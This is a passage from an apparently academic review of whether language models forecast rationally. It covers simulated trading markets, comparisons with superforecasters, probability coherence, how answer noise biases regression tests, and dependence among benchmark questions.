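The large models did overestimate persistence when they forecast five periods ahead, but the practical size of this bias is hard to judge from ρ̂ because the calculation takes a fifth root. At ρ = 0.4, the right weight on the latest value is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. A forecaster that uses a weight of 0.05 has a perceived persistence of 0.05^(1/5) = 0.55, which looks like a serious mistake. But if the latest value is 50, it forecasts 2.5 instead of 0.5, and a difference of 2 is small in a series whose shocks have a standard deviation of 20. The fifth root magnifies errors most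 when persistence is low, which is where the researchers found the largest bias.

A third version of the experiment is stronger evidence against the models' rationality. The researchers told the models the rule behind the series, including that ρ was a fixed number between 0 and 1, but not its value. The large models' one-period forecasts then became more biased. Extra information cannot make a rational forecaster less accurate on average, because the forecaster could always ignore it.

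The same researchers asked models ten questions from psychology experiments on faulty beliefs, such as neglecting base rates or expecting a run of coin tosses to even out. They asked each question 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a majority of rational answers on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, Llama 3 70B on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Larger and newer models did better, but the questions come from published research, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

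### Models as traders

In a simulated market, researchers can run several of the regression tests on the same forecasts. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) had models trade a share for 30 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Since 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout. Each of six models traded in three markets with 20 copies of itself. The newest model, Mistral Large, came out in November 2024.

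In every round, each trader forecast the price for that round and for two, five and ten rounds later. The table gives the average errors for the shortest and longest forecasts. A negative error means the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster | Average error, current round | Average error, ten rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.09 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | −1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | −2.05 |
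| Mistral Large | 0.00 | −2.38 |
| Grok-2 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.54 | −8.64 |
| People | 1.67 | −0.53 |

Most models were nearly unbiased for the current round but too optimistic about later ones. GPT-4o's forecasts for ten rounds ahead were about 2 units too high, in a market where the average price was about 15. Its forecasts for the current round were about right, so it must have lowered its forecast for a given round by about 2 units on average as that round approached, which violates the martingale property.

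The traders had little reason to remove small biases, because they earned a bonus for any forecast within 2.5 units of the price. This excuses only part of GPT-4o's error, because at least a quarter of its ten-round forecasts were 3 or more units too high and missed the bonus.

Henning and colleagues ran three tests on each trader and counted how many traders showed no statistically significant fault. A different model came top in each:

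- **Average error of zero.** GPT-4o did best for the current round. Every GPT-3.5 trader failed for all four horizons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had pass rates similar to people's, which fell as the horizon grew.
- **No serial correlation in current-round errors.** GPT-3.5 did best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 did worst.
- **No correlation between the forecast and its error.** Gemini 1.5 Pro did best at every horizon. Most GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o traders failed.

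GPT-3.5 passed the second test, but a trader can pass without being rational because the regression's intercept absorbs any constant bias. A trader that forecasts 1.5 units too high in every round can still pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure is less serious than it sounds, because its current-round errors had a standard deviation of only 0.49 units, so even a perfect correction would have improved its forecasts very little. With at most 30 rounds per trader, the test may also have had too little data to detect faults in the traders that passed.

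Saxena and colleagues ran the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on newer models. In their market, the price depends on the average forecast F̄ of the next price, with an interest rate of 5% and an average dividend of 3:

pₜ = (F̄ₜ₊₁ + 3) / 1.05

If every trader forecasts 60, the price is 60. The table shows the percentage of traders for whom the regression did not reject an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Each market had six copies of one model, and each model had 6 to 20 markets.

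| Forecaster | Traders that passed | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 0% |
| o3 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 40% |
| People | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 17% | 100% |
| R1-Llama | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 0% |
| OLMO 3 Think | 5% | 100% |
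| OLMO 3 Instruct | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% |

The range is very wide, and the models at the top are mostly the more capable ones. They date from 2025, so they are more relevant to current models than GPT-4 is, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones.

Gemini 3 Flash got a perfect score because it forecast exactly 60 every time and the price was always 60. There was no variation from which to estimate a slope, so it passed because it made no errors. This was easier than it sounds, since the price depended on the traders' own forecasts. If six identical traders all kept forecasting 100, the price would be 98.1, and each would be off by only 1.9 despite valuing the asset far above 60.

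OpenAI's o3 produced a bubble in every market, yet 78% of its traders passed. This is possible because rational expectations allow some bubbles. Suppose the price follows

pₜ = 60 + c · 1.05ᵗ

for some positive constant c. If everyone forecasts the next price correctly, the market formula gives

(60 + c · 1.05ᵗ⁺¹ + 3) / 1.05 = 60 + c · 1.05ᵗ

which is the price they expected. The asset is overpriced, but nobody makes a forecast error. Saxena and colleagues checked whether the gap above 60 grew faster than 5% per period, which would rule out this kind of bubble. It did so significantly in only 17% of o3's bubbles, against 95% for Qwen3-14B. But o3's bubbles took only about eight periods to form, so the check had few observations to work with.

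The best models looked less impressive when they traded with different models. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash trader in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. The Gemini trader first forecast 60, then started following the trend. It earned 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen traders and 1,300 for a perfect forecast. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch but earned only 320.1, less than the Qwen traders in its market.

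Saxena and colleagues conclude that neither model fully matched rational expectations in these markets. Their benchmark assumes that the trader knows how the other five forecast, but the models were given neither the other traders' strategies nor the price formula. Low earnings therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Flash misused the information it had.

### Accuracy against expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast real events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. In that system, one model writes sub-questions and searches for news, several models make forecasts, and another model combines the forecasts. A test of whether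 the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern unique events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require little more than looking up data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. A more serious limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison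 relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions that people and machines answered.

Metaculus had professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, where zero would be a tie. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

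The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data fit a tie very well but also fit a lead of about 6 points for either side. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a narrower range for the spring, from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individual people still did better than individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places.

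In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and he considers the matter largely settled. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems built around language models. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

### Equal accuracy without efficiency

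A tie with the best human forecasters would be a remarkable achievement, but it wouldn't show that either side is rational. Suppose the evidence justifies 80% on half of a set of questions and 20% on the rest. A cautious forecaster says 70% and 30%, and a bold one says 90% and 10%. Both are always 10 points off, so they have the same Brier score:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.17

A rational forecaster would score 0.16. The cautious forecaster has a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the bold one has a slope of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so both make predictable errors in opposite directions. The average of their forecasts is exactly right. The two would tie in a contest with any number of questions.

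Combining forecasts can also help when both forecasters are efficient but have different information, which may explain part of AIA Forecaster's improvement when combined with market prices.

ForecastBench provides a clearer test of efficiency because each question from a prediction platform comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A forecaster could copy that price, so a rational forecaster must do at least as well as the price on average.

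Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculated what copying would score. ForecastBench converts a Brier score B, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

(1 − √B) × 100

In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.93, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.085. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. This count may overstate how many models are inefficient. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so some of their models may never have seen the price, and some entries could have fallen just below 70.93 by chance.

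ForecastBench's own models provide cleaner evidence, because the organisers ran them on identical questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

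Seeing the price made these models' forecasts much more accurate, but their adjustments to it made their Brier scores about 0.017 worse than if they had repeated it. Their forecasts are therefore not efficient with respect to the price, a single number in the prompt.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters pass this test comfortably. But beating the copied price is weak evidence of efficiency, because each forecaster also had access to much other information. It can also be hard to tell how much of a good score comes from the forecaster rather than the market. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so most of its accuracy on those questions could have come from the market. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them.

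Dominus reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. That comparison uses the market price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompts. Doing worse than the newer price shows inefficiency only if the forecaster could have looked it up.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Accuracy contests score each question separately, so a forecaster can do well even if its answers to related questions contradict one another. Rational probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they jointly obey the rules of probability. If they do not, someone can offer the forecaster a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss.

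Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will fail. The model should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it fails. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not the bill passes.

Incoherence makes some errors predictable with certainty. Let the two probabilities add up to 1 + δ. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the two errors must add up to

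1 − (1 + δ) = −δ

No record of past outcomes is needed to know this, because lowering each forecast by δ/2 reduces the sum of the two squared errors by δ²/2 in every case. In the example, δ is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.005 in total, or 0.0025 per question. A model could therefore be clearly incoherent with almost no effect on its leaderboard score.

Conditional questions offer more chances for contradiction. Alexander lists them among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, with the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning. It puts the chance of a crash at 20% if they win and 10% if they lose. The overall chance of a crash must then be

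0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16

If the model answers 25% when asked about a crash directly, its probabilities are incoherent by 9 points. A bettor could guarantee a profit of $0.09 per $1 at stake by selling the model a ticket on a crash and buying conditional bets that cover the payout.

The martingale property provides a related check that uses only data the model generates. Suppose a model sees ten flips of a possibly biased coin, seven of them heads, and gives a probability p that the next flip will be heads. The researcher lets the model generate that flip itself, adds it to the record and asks about the following flip. Let a be the new probability if the model generated heads and b the new probability if it generated tails. Since the order of the flips carries no information, a coherent forecaster must satisfy

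p = pa + (1 − p)b

A Bayesian who starts with no preference among possible biases gives p = 8/12. After one more flip, the probability becomes 9/13 if it lands heads and 8/13 if it lands tails, and the weighted average is again 8/12. Suppose a model gives 65%, then 70% after heads or 60% after tails. Its weighted average is 66.5%, so flips generated from its own forecast would raise that forecast by 1.5 points on average.

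The generated flips contain no information about the real coin, so this drift is evidence of inconsistency even though the test uses no real outcomes. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a model that always answers 50% satisfies the equation even for a coin that always lands heads.

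## How noisy forecasts produce false verdicts

A language model can fail most of these tests even if it weighs its evidence perfectly, because its answers vary at random and that variation looks like overreaction to news in those tests.

### How much the answers vary

A language model usually picks each word or number in its answer at random from the likely options, so the same prompt can produce 60% one time and 70% the next. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, measured this variation in GPT-5.4. They asked the model to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, and they sent each of 6,075 prompts three times. The three answers to a prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.22 points, and about 96% of the total variation came from differences between prompts.

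Forecasts of real events can vary much more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had a search tool, lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging ten independent answers removes nine-tenths of their variance from the average squared error, so the variance was about 0.011, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. For AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the average of ten, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. Some of this variation may reflect different information, since separate searches can find different articles.

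Researchers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely option. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, describes six runs of the same test on GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero in which the scores still differed by up to 13 questions out of 1,540. The paper attributes this to the hosting service and to borderline cases, including some in the automatic judge's marking.

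A judge model that reads another model's reasoning adds its own variation. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored explanations from forecasting tournaments for 60 patterns. Their scores correlated at only 0.65. Changing the prompt altered between 5% and 18% of GPT-4o's scores.

### What noise does to a rational forecaster

Let the recorded forecast be

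f = q + ε

Here q is the forecaster's true belief and ε is measurement noise. We assume the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the belief, the outcome and the noise in any other forecast. V is the variance of beliefs across questions, U is the variance of updates and N is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the forecaster is rational, its first beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points (V = 0.04), and its updates and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points (U = N = 0.01). The GPT-5.1 forecasts contained about this much noise.

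A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. For the martingale slope, the recorded revision is

f₂ − f₁ = (q₂ − q₁) + ε₂ − ε₁

The noise ε₁ raises the first forecast and lowers the revision by the same amount, so their covariance is −N. The variance of the first forecast is V + N, and the slope is

−N / (V + N) = −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.20

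An answer that comes out too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, even if the forecaster has learned nothing.

In the error-on-revision regression, noise in the second forecast raises the revision and lowers the error, so the covariance is again −N. The revision contains two draws of noise, which makes its variance U + 2N:

−N / (U + 2N) = −0.01 / 0.03 = −0.33

The forecaster moves its forecast exactly as far as the news warrants, but this slope, taken at face value, means that it moves 1.5 times as far.

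Two adjacent revisions both include the noise in the middle forecast, but with opposite signs. Their covariance is −N and each has a variance of U + 2N, so their correlation is also −0.33.

In the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, noise makes the forecasts more spread out without making them any more closely related to the outcomes. For the first forecast, the slope is

V / (V + N) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80

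The rational forecaster's answers therefore look too extreme.

One remedy is to ask the same question several times at each date and average the answers. Averaging ten independent answers reduces N from 0.01 to 0.001.

| Test | Rational value | One answer | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale slope | 0 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Error-on-revision slope | 0 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Correlation of adjacent revisions | 0 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
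| Mincer-Zarnowitz slope | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Even ten answers leave a visible bias in the two tests that use revisions, because updates are often small compared with the differences between questions. If noise made up 4% of the variance of a rational forecaster's answers, as it did in GPT-5.4's ratings, the forecaster's martingale slope would be only about −0.04. But if its typical update were 5 points and its noise 2.22 points, its error-on-revision slope would be −0.14. When there is no news, U is zero and this slope is −0.5, however small the noise.

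Noise also makes probabilities contradict each other. If a model estimates the probabilities of an event and its opposite separately, with 10 percentage points of independent noise in each estimate, their sum will typically miss 100% by about 14 points. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs reduced the squared error on this check by 76%, so most of the inconsistency came from variation between runs.

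### Two corrections for noisy beliefs

Repeating a whole experiment ten times can be expensive. Akke and colleagues used two corrections that need only one recorded belief per round. They report that Claude Opus 4.8 identified the noise bias while searching for bugs, but its proposed fix did not remove all of the bias.

The first correction is for the martingale slope. It uses the forecast from one round earlier, f₀, to estimate how f₁ is related to the next revision:

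Cov(f₂ − f₁, f₀) / Cov(f₁, f₀)

The noise in f₀ does not appear in f₁ or f₂, so it does not affect either covariance. For a rational agent, the true update is also unrelated to f₀, so the slope is zero. Economists call f₀ an instrument, meaning a variable related to the true belief but not to the error in measuring it.

The method needs forecasts from three dates and opening beliefs that differ between questions, so it would not work for the second revision of the invented forecaster that opens at 50% on every question. With only two dates, a researcher could ask each question twice on the first date and use one answer as the instrument for the other.

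The second correction is for belief movement. Each recorded change contains two draws of noise, so noise adds 2N to the average movement per step. Noise also lowers measured uncertainty by N at both the start and the end of a step, so it cancels out of the uncertainty reduction. In the worked example, the rational agent's movement rises from 0.01 to 0.03 per step while its uncertainty reduction stays at 0.01.

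In this model, even noise with a tenth of the variance of the updates would produce 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, the same excess that Augenblick and Rabin found in human forecasts. Rounding seems to do less harm. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding beliefs to the nearest 5% left the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction at 1.00, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09.

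Akke and colleagues estimated the extra movement from the product of adjacent revisions, which share one draw of noise. If the true updates are unrelated, this product averages −N. They multiplied it by −2 to get 2N and subtracted the result from the movement. In the example, subtracting 0.02 from the recorded 0.03 leaves the correct 0.01.

Akke and colleagues checked both corrections on an artificial rational agent that searched for a hidden combination of components. Each test gave the agent the number of correct components, plus some random error, and it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then added as much noise to the recorded beliefs as they had estimated in the judge's readings of the language models. The results come from 300 simulated searches.

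| Measure | Rational value | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale slope | 0 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | 0 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Before correction, both measures wrongly indicated overreaction, and their 95% intervals excluded zero. After correction, both intervals included zero.

### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that noise in one round is unrelated to noise in the next, which may be untrue when a model can see its earlier answers. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its own earlier forecasts for the same person and told it that continuity mattered, so an answer that was high by chance could also have raised the next one.

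Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent rounds and 0.25 between rounds two apart. For the second update in the worked example, the rational agent's martingale slope would be −0.08 without the correction and −0.06 with it. The subtraction would remove only half of the extra movement.

Noise that stays exactly the same in every round cancels out of revisions, so it does not make a rational forecaster fail tests that use revisions. But it still lowers the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, and averaging can't remove it because every answer shares the same error.

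The noise model is also wrong for beliefs near 0 and 1. If the true belief is 2% and the noise is 5 points up or down, the recorded belief can't fall to −3%, so it will be 0% or 7%, which averages 3.5%. The noise no longer averages zero, and its average depends on the belief. Akke and colleagues repeated their check with beliefs concentrated near the limits, and the corrections still worked. However, the check used the same normal distribution of noise for every belief, and the noise in real readings near 0 or 1 can't follow that distribution.

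*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) deals with a similar limit in a study of people who reported their uncertainty with a slider. It adds random error to the reports on a log-odds scale, which is unbounded, to see whether the classification of people's biases changes. The same check would be useful for language models, because if a little added noise changes the verdict, the noise already in the data may have affected it too.

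The subtraction can also remove real overreaction. The invented overshooter moves from 50% to 75% after good news and then back to 68.75%. Its beliefs contain no noise, but its two revisions have opposite signs. On the second revision, its movement exceeds its uncertainty reduction by 0.031. The correction would estimate the noise at −2 × 0.25 × (−0.0625), which is also 0.031, and would remove the whole excess. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction in language models after this subtraction, so this flaw does not weaken their finding.

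### What noise can explain in the dispute

Independent noise lowers martingale slopes, so it can't by itself explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues interpret as entrenchment. They did not correct for noise, and the true slopes may be larger than the ones they reported. If all the disagreement between their main judge and the other judge models were independent noise, a rational model would have had a measured slope between −0.22 and −0.25. The bias was probably smaller, because a judge may misread the start and end of the same text in the same way.

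Noise is a more serious problem for claims of overreaction, such as those based on Qwen3-32B's negative error-on-revision slopes in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*. Consider a forecaster that knows the right answer for every series but reports it with random noise that has a standard deviation of 15. A shock has a standard deviation of 20, so the rational revision has a variance of 400ρ², where ρ is the persistence. The noisy forecaster's slope is therefore

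−225 / (400ρ² + 450)

| Persistence (ρ) | Slope measured for Qwen3-32B | Rational forecaster with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

The match is close, and noise alone reproduces the steeper slopes at lower persistence, but this doesn't show that noise was the cause. The noise would have to be very large, and even then the forecasts would have a standard deviation of only 15 at zero persistence, compared with 18.9 for Qwen3-32B's forecasts. A warning about extrapolation also made the slopes less negative, which is easier to explain if the model was extrapolating. Asking the model to forecast each series several times would show how much of the slope comes from noise.

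Noise is less of a problem for the evidence from stock returns. As with perceived persistence, noise in the forecasts does not bias the estimated weight on past values, so it can't explain why the models gave the latest return so much weight.

Noise can even make a forecaster appear to neglect evidence. Suppose a researcher regresses the error on the forecast and on news that the forecaster used correctly. Because the noisy forecast is an imperfect record of the forecaster's belief, the news provides further information about that belief. If the news raised the belief, its coefficient will be positive, as if the forecaster had given it too little weight. For the same reason, a market price can improve a noisy forecast even if the model already took the price fully into account.

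### Too confident and too cautious in the same data

Psychologists encountered a related problem with human judgement. Some studies compared people's answers with a known correct probability and found the answers too cautious. Others grouped answers by stated probability, checked how often people were right, and found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people form true judgements but report them with random error.

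Suppose, for example, that the right probability is 20%, 50% or 80%, equally often. The forecaster knows it, but noise either multiplies or divides the reported odds by four, with equal chance. When the right probability is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the forecaster reports either 16 to 1 (94%) or even odds (50%).

| Right probability | Possible reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% or 50% | 28% |
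| 50% | 20% or 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% or 94% | 72% |

When the right answer is 80%, the forecaster reports 72% on average, which looks too cautious. But when it reports 94%, the event happens only 80% of the time, and when it reports 80%, the event happens only half the time. These reports look overconfident, although the forecaster's judgement is neither too cautious nor overconfident.

In this example, the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope for single answers is 0.46, which indicates forecasts that are far too extreme. If the researcher averages the probabilities from many answers to each question, the forecasts become 28%, 50% and 72%, and the slope rises to 1.36, which indicates forecasts that are too timid. Averaging probabilities can therefore make forecasts look hedged even when every answer rests on the same evidence. Averaging the log odds instead would recover the right probabilities.

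### Belief and report

Whether noise counts as a fault depends on whether the test is about the model's belief or its report. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) treats a model as a random process that can give a different probability each time someone asks it the same question. One can define the model's belief as the average of those answers, which makes each report a single draw. He et al. set aside what a model believes internally and measure only the belief that its text expresses.

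A researcher who wants to know whether a model gives evidence the right weight should remove the noise, but a person who asks the model only once gets an answer that reflects both its belief and the noise. A single answer from GPT-5.1 had a Brier score 0.010 worse than the average of ten answers. By comparison, underreaction worsened the Brier score of the invented forecaster that moved only 60% of the way by 0.0064.

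Users can also predict the errors in single reports. If the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 0.80 and forecasts average 50%, a user who receives a forecast of 70% should lower it to 66%. Augenblick and Rabin argue that when random error is very large, it may be better to detect it as a departure from rationality than to remove it.

It would still be misleading to call this fault overreaction. An overreacting model should respond less to news, but if a noisy, otherwise rational model did the same, it would neglect good evidence and its answers would be just as noisy. Harvey (1997) raised a similar objection in the debate about human judgement, arguing that those who attributed overconfidence to random error seemed to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

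Training can change how noisy a model is. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. They used a statistical model to divide each copy's errors into bias, lack of information and noise. The copies trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1653 and 0.1648. But the copy trained on the logarithmic score was almost certainly less noisy, while the one trained on the Brier score made better use of information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a less noisy forecaster may be preferable for people who act on individual forecasts, while noise matters less to people who can average several.

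## Dependent questions, leaked answers and unknown costs

A researcher can remove all the noise from a model's forecasts and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example because one unexpected event determined the outcomes of half the questions or because the model already had access to the answers.

### Forecasts that share the same surprises

Suppose a forecaster predicts every month how much prices will rise over the next twelve months. The January and February forecasts cover eleven of the same months, so an unexpected jump in oil prices in June makes both too low. If the monthly surprises are independent and of similar size, the errors of forecasts made k months apart have a correlation of

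(12 − k) / 12

For neighbouring months, the correlation between forecast errors is 0.92, even if the forecaster is rational. The forecaster could not have used January's error to improve February's forecast, because it learns that error only a year later. A fair test for serial correlation therefore compares errors at least twelve months apart, which are uncorrelated for a rational forecaster.

Questions on different subjects can also depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about US politics in 2025, many of which depended on the 2024 presidential election. In an extreme case, a hundred questions all resolve yes if one candidate wins and no if the other does, and each candidate has a 50% chance. A rational forecaster answers 50% every time, so its errors are either all +0.5 or all −0.5.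 A researcher who treats these as a hundred independent results will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is heavily biased, whichever candidate wins.

A forecaster that bets everything on one candidate has an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as the rational forecaster's 0.25. But half the time it makes no errors and tops the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the best performer among many models has probably benefited from being overconfident and lucky. They do not know whether current models bet this way, though the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest for people admitted to doing something similar.

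Most groups of questions are less closely linked. Let each group contain m questions, let σ² be the variance of an error, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in the same group. The sum of the errors in one group has a variance of

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

With independent errors it would be mσ², so dependence multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 1,000 questions in groups of 50 with ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9. Those questions carry as much information about the average error as 1,000/5.9, or about 170, independent ones. The true standard error is 2.4 times what the usual formula gives, and a test that should reject a rational forecaster 5% of the time will do so about 42% of the time. Writing more questions about the same 20 events would hardly help, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200.

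The loss of effective sample size is smaller for a slope if the explanatory variable differs within groups. If the revisions in a group have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the multiplier for the error-on-revision slope is 1 + 49 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.45, which leaves an effective sample of about 290. If the revisions are uncorrelated, the multiplier is 1 and the effective sample is the full sample.

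Real benchmarks can draw heavily on one source. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench questions in which 3,220 of 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflicts.

### Standard errors for dependent questions

Clustered standard errors allow for this kind of dependence without requiring an estimate of ρ. Let x be the explanatory variable, measured from its average, and u the part of the error that the regression leaves unexplained. If the questions were independent, a researcher could estimate the variance of the slope as

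Σ(xu)² / (Σx²)²

where the sums run over all questions. The clustered version adds up xu within each group before squaring:

Σ(group total of xu)² / (Σx²)²

When a shared surprise pushes the products in a group in the same direction, they add up and the estimated variance rises. Unrelated products mostly cancel, so the two formulas roughly agree.

The researcher still has to choose the groups so that a surprise in one does not affect another. The method also needs many groups, and with only 20 it tends to make results look more certain than they are. No formula can correct for a single event that affected every group, as the COVID-19 pandemic might have done. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that a given election is uncertain in only one of them.

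For forecasts in time order, researchers use autocorrelation-robust standard errors, often in a version named after the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West. These add the covariances between nearby dates to the variance, usually with less weight on dates further apart. For the monthly inflation forecasts above, the variance of the average error should rise by a factor of

1 + 2 × (11 + 10 + … + 1) / 12 = 12

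Ten years of monthly forecasts therefore provide roughly as much information about bias as ten forecasts that don't overlap. That is a small sample for any of these corrections, which are reliable only when the data cover a much longer period than the overlap.

Asking a model for the same forecast more often doesn't add outcomes to score it against. In *ChatMacro*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They made nearly 10,000 requests but had only 14 monthly values to check the model's estimates of current inflation against. They sensibly averaged each month's answers before scoring them.

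### Many tests on many models

If a researcher runs eight tests on each of twelve rational models at the 5% level, about five of the 96 tests will reject rationality by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be above 99%. A researcher who reports only the most striking results can therefore appear to find irrationality in any set of models.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below about 0.0005. It keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% or less, even when the tests are related, but it makes real faults harder to detect. Researchers can also report every test and compare the number of rejections with the number expected by chance.

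Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models answer the same questions and learn from much of the same text. If an unexpected ceasefire makes twelve models' forecasts wrong in the same direction, all twelve errors come from one surprise. Measurements of AI progress have a similar problem. Costa (2026) audited 71 of them in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found that 52 came from one research programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources.

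### Answers from the training data

The surest way to prevent a model from having seen the answers is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, but then the researcher has to wait for the outcomes. Many studies instead tell the model to use only information available up to a chosen past date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria e Castro and Leibovici, 2024), Google's PaLM produced inflation forecasts for 2019 to 2023, a period that had already ended, and was more accurate than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years.

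Alam and colleagues compared this method with real forecasting, using the same prompt for both. They measured GPT-4 Turbo's estimates of current inflation against those of the Cleveland Federal Reserve's statistical model. The table shows the ratio of the models' average squared errors and how often each model got the direction of the monthly change wrong.

| Period | Type of forecast | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error relative to Cleveland's | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland |
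|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Simulated, before training cutoff | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
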